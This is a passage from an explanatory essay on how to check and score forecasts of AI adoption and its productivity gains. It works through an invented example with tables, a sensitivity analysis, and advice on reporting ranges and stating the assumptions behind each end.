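Forecasts that are too low can also be proved wrong sooner than ones that are too high. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions about the end of December, of which 50 will prove too low and 50 too high. By October, AI may already have passed 30 of the low ones, but none of the high ones can be proved wrong until the year ends. An October review would find 30 errors on the low side and none on the high side, although the forecasts were balanced. Todd's review came out in October, and the FrontierMath and superforecaster revenue forecasts were both for the end of December. His own forecast of $225 billion may be too high, but no one can confirm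 that until January. The work-hours forecast and the one in *AI 2027* don't have this problem, because their dates had passed.

People also choose which forecasts to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions, and by early September it had settled five of eleven. The only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses were all too optimistic, and three were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Loud predictions are usually ambitious, so a list of them will contain more overestimates than a panel survey would. The Ledger also scores more strictly, counting a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic.

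## Working through one forecast with numbers

The invented forecast below shows how much each check can change the answer. Its inputs are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates of what AI will do.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms of equal size. AI has raised output per worker by 5% at the 200 firms that use it. Another 400 firms say they will adopt it within two years, and the other 400 say they won't. A forecaster counts 600 users, gives each a 5% gain and averages over all the firms:

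$$\frac{600 \times 5\%}{1{,}000} = 3.0\%$$

The 200 existing users already account for a gain of 1.0%, so the forecaster expects AI to add another 2.0 points in two years.

### The checks in order

The forecaster never defined "user", so here it means a firm whose staff use AI for work at least weekly at the end of the two years. A firm that buys a subscription and abandons it is an adopter but not a user. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its bank records, where an adopter is a business that has ever paid for AI and a user is one that paid for it during the period in question.

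**Price.** Both cases below assume that firms go on paying about what they pay now.

In the cautious case, 50% of the firms that said they would adopt AI do so, as do 5% of those that said they wouldn't. In the improving-technology case, better products raise those shares to 80% and 30%. If firms know their own chances of adopting, Manski's bounds allow anything from 200 to 600 new adopters. The forecaster's 400 is the midpoint of that range, so taking the answers at face value doesn't necessarily make a forecast too high.

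Some adopters never become weekly users after purchase. The cautious case assumes that 75% of adopters become weekly users, and the improving case assumes 90%.

**Institutional friction.** Friction has no separate number because it lowers the shares that adopt and reach regular use. It can also make many firms adopt, or fail to adopt, together. Suppose 100 of the 400 intenders are clinics waiting for one health authority's approval. In the cautious case, there would then be 270 new adopters if the authority approved and 170 if it didn't. The average would still be 220 if the two rulings were equally likely.

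In the cautious case, existing users still see an economic gain of 5%, while new users gain less, at 2%, because firms with more to gain tend to adopt earlier. In the improving case, existing users gain 8% and new ones 4%.

| Step | Original forecast | Cautious case | Improving-technology case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Firms that said yes and adopt | 400 (100%) | 200 (50%) | 320 (80%) |
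| Firms that said no and adopt | 0 | 20 (5%) | 120 (30%) |
| New adopters | 400 | 220 | 440 |
| New adopters who reach regular use | 400 (100%) | 165 (75%) | 396 (90%) |
| Total users | 600 | 365 | 596 |
| Gain per existing user | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Gain per new user | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Aggregate gain from existing users | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.60% |
| Aggregate gain from new users | 2.00% | 0.33% | 1.58% |
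| Total aggregate gain | 3.00% | 1.33% | 3.18% |

The cautious case has 39% fewer users than the forecast but a 56% smaller gain. The forecast looks even less accurate as a prediction of change, because new users add 0.33 points instead of 2.0, about a sixth as much.

The improving case almost matches the forecast, but for different reasons. About 108 of its 396 new users are firms that said they wouldn't adopt AI, and existing users contribute 0.6 points more than the forecaster assumed. Someone who saw only the final 3.18% might conclude that the forecaster's method was sound.

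### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the cautious case and raises one input at a time to its value in the improving case, then does the reverse.

| Input | Cautious and improving values | Change in gain, starting from the cautious case | Change in gain, starting from the improving case | Change in users, starting from the cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per existing user | 5%, 8% | +0.60 points | −0.60 points | 0 |
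| Gain per new user | 2%, 4% | +0.33 | −0.79 | 0 |
| Firms that said yes and adopt | 50%, 80% | +0.18 | −0.43 | +90 |
| Firms that said no and adopt | 5%, 30% | +0.15 | −0.36 | +75 |
| New adopters who reach regular use | 75%, 90% | +0.07 | −0.26 | +33 |

The total gain depends most on the gain per existing user in the cautious case, although that figure has nothing to do with who adopts next. In the improving case, the gain per new user matters most because it applies to 396 firms instead of 165. Neither figure affects the number of users, which depends most on how many of the firms that intend to adopt actually do.

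These rankings help in deciding which input to research first, but they leave out how the inputs combine. Starting from the cautious case, the five increases add about 1.3 points in total when made separately and 1.85 when made together, because the inputs multiply each other.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes changing one factor at a time as the most popular way to test a model. Saltelli (2016) calculates that this method leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored in a model with ten factors, and recommends spreading the tests as evenly as possible.

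Five inputs with two values each give 32 combinations, few enough to calculate them all. Only the improving case reaches the forecaster's 3.0%. The middle half of the results fall between about 1.8% and 2.4%.

That doesn't mean the forecast has a one in 32 chance of being right. The inputs would probably rise together, since a much better model could persuade hesitant firms to adopt AI and also raise gains everywhere. A forecaster who treated the inputs as independent would underestimate the chance of either extreme.

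### Evidence for each input

**Gain per existing user.** The best evidence would track output over several years at firms that use AI and compare it with output at similar firms that don't. *How Organizations Use AI* found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise grew partly because firms that already had it used it more, which makes a rising gain plausible. But more use doesn't necessarily mean more output. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity rose only modestly with the amount a firm spent on AI, and that whether it invested at all mattered more. That is some evidence against a jump from 5% to 8%. Even 5% is high, because the average implied gain in their survey was only 0.6% in 2025, though that average includes firms that had not invested in AI.

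**Gain per new user.** Without a randomized rollout, a forecaster mostly has to rely on what executives expect. In the same survey, the median expected gain for 2026 was 1.6% at firms with fewer than 500 employees and 2.4% at larger ones. The cautious case uses 2%, which is between the two, though executives' expectations have so far been well above actual results.

A forecaster needs records that link each firm's yes or no to what it did later. Totals aren't enough, because 220 firms would also adopt if 30% of those that said yes and 25% of those that said no did so. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that firms' six-month expectations closely matched their later use, but this offers little reassurance here because the invented firms expect a rise of 40 points in two years.

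It also matters who answered the survey. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of specialized groups were impostors. Their own American survey does not pay respondents, and Atlanta Fed staff verify the executives' identities.

A survey of existing firms leaves out firms founded later, which may adopt AI sooner. JPMorganChase found that 6.5% of the small businesses that first appeared in its data in 2025 paid for AI in their first month, up from 1.6% of those that appeared in 2023. The example keeps the same 1,000 firms throughout, so it would miss growth from new firms.

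**New adopters who reach regular use.** JPMorganChase also sorts small businesses that pay for AI into consistent and sporadic users, based on how often and how much they pay. The ratio of consistent to sporadic users rose from about 1.2 in 2023 to about 1.7 in 2025, equivalent to a rise in the consistent share from roughly 55% to 63%. The cautious case's 75% therefore looks optimistic. Using 63% lowers the aggregate gain only from 1.33% to 1.28%, so this input may not be worth much more research. Like Ramp's index, this measure relies on payments, which only roughly indicate use.

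### Reporting the range

Manski (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for the common practice of giving exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. The forecaster's 3.0% is an example. A better version would give a range and what each end depends on:

In two years, between 365 and 596 of the 1,000 firms will use AI at least weekly, up from 200. AI will have raised output per worker by 1.3% to 3.2% across all firms, compared with 1.0% now. Both ends assume that prices stay about the same. The low end assumes that the tools improve little, that half of the firms planning to adopt do so, and that new users gain 2%. The high end assumes that the tools improve enough to raise existing users' gain from 5% to 8%, that new users gain 4%, and that 30% of the firms that now say they won't adopt do so.

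This version is easier to update. If adoption followed the high path but existing users still gained only 5%, the forecast would fall from 3.2% to 2.6%.

The conditions should be specific enough for someone else to check. Karger and colleagues did this for AI capabilities in their survey of economists and other forecasters. In their "slow" scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In their "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that would take five days. A capability counts only if AI does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

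Karger and colleagues also asked for the probability of each scenario, which a forecaster can use to calculate an average gain. If the cautious case has a 60% chance and the improving case 40%, the expected gain is about 2.1%. That figure is useful for a budget that needs one number, but both cases should appear beside it because the gain would not be 2.1% in either one.

### Signs that a forecast has skipped a check

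Some checks take only a few minutes with a published forecast. The size of each error below is for the cautious case.

- **The forecast doesn't define use.** Counting all 220 new adopters as regular users would raise the gain from 1.33% to 1.44%. The error can be much larger in the adoption rate itself. Allen treats the finding that 78% of the labour force works at firms using AI as an upper limit on access to the tools. Anyone who read it as the share of workers using them would be far too high.
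- **The number of new adopters equals the number of firms that said yes.** Taking intentions at face value would raise the gain to 1.60%, even with the other inputs unchanged.
- **The forecast has no price, or assumes that a discount or subsidy will last.** If a discount ended and a fifth of the new users left, the number of users would fall from 365 to 332 and the gain to 1.26%. Small businesses that began paying for AI in 2024 spent a median of about $21 a month at first, according to JPMorganChase, compared with about $50 for those that started in 2019. Some of the newer customers may simply need less, but others may be there only because the entry price is low.
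- **Everyone gets the same average gain.** Giving new users the existing users' 5% would raise the total to 1.83%, the largest of these four errors. Baslandze and colleagues found that gains in 2025 were about 0.8 points higher at firms that invested in AI largely to improve their products, and similarly higher where the aim was to reach customers. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs had no clear advantage. But firms' motives and sectors together explained only about 6% of the variation, so a forecaster who knows why a firm bought AI still can't predict its gain with much confidence.
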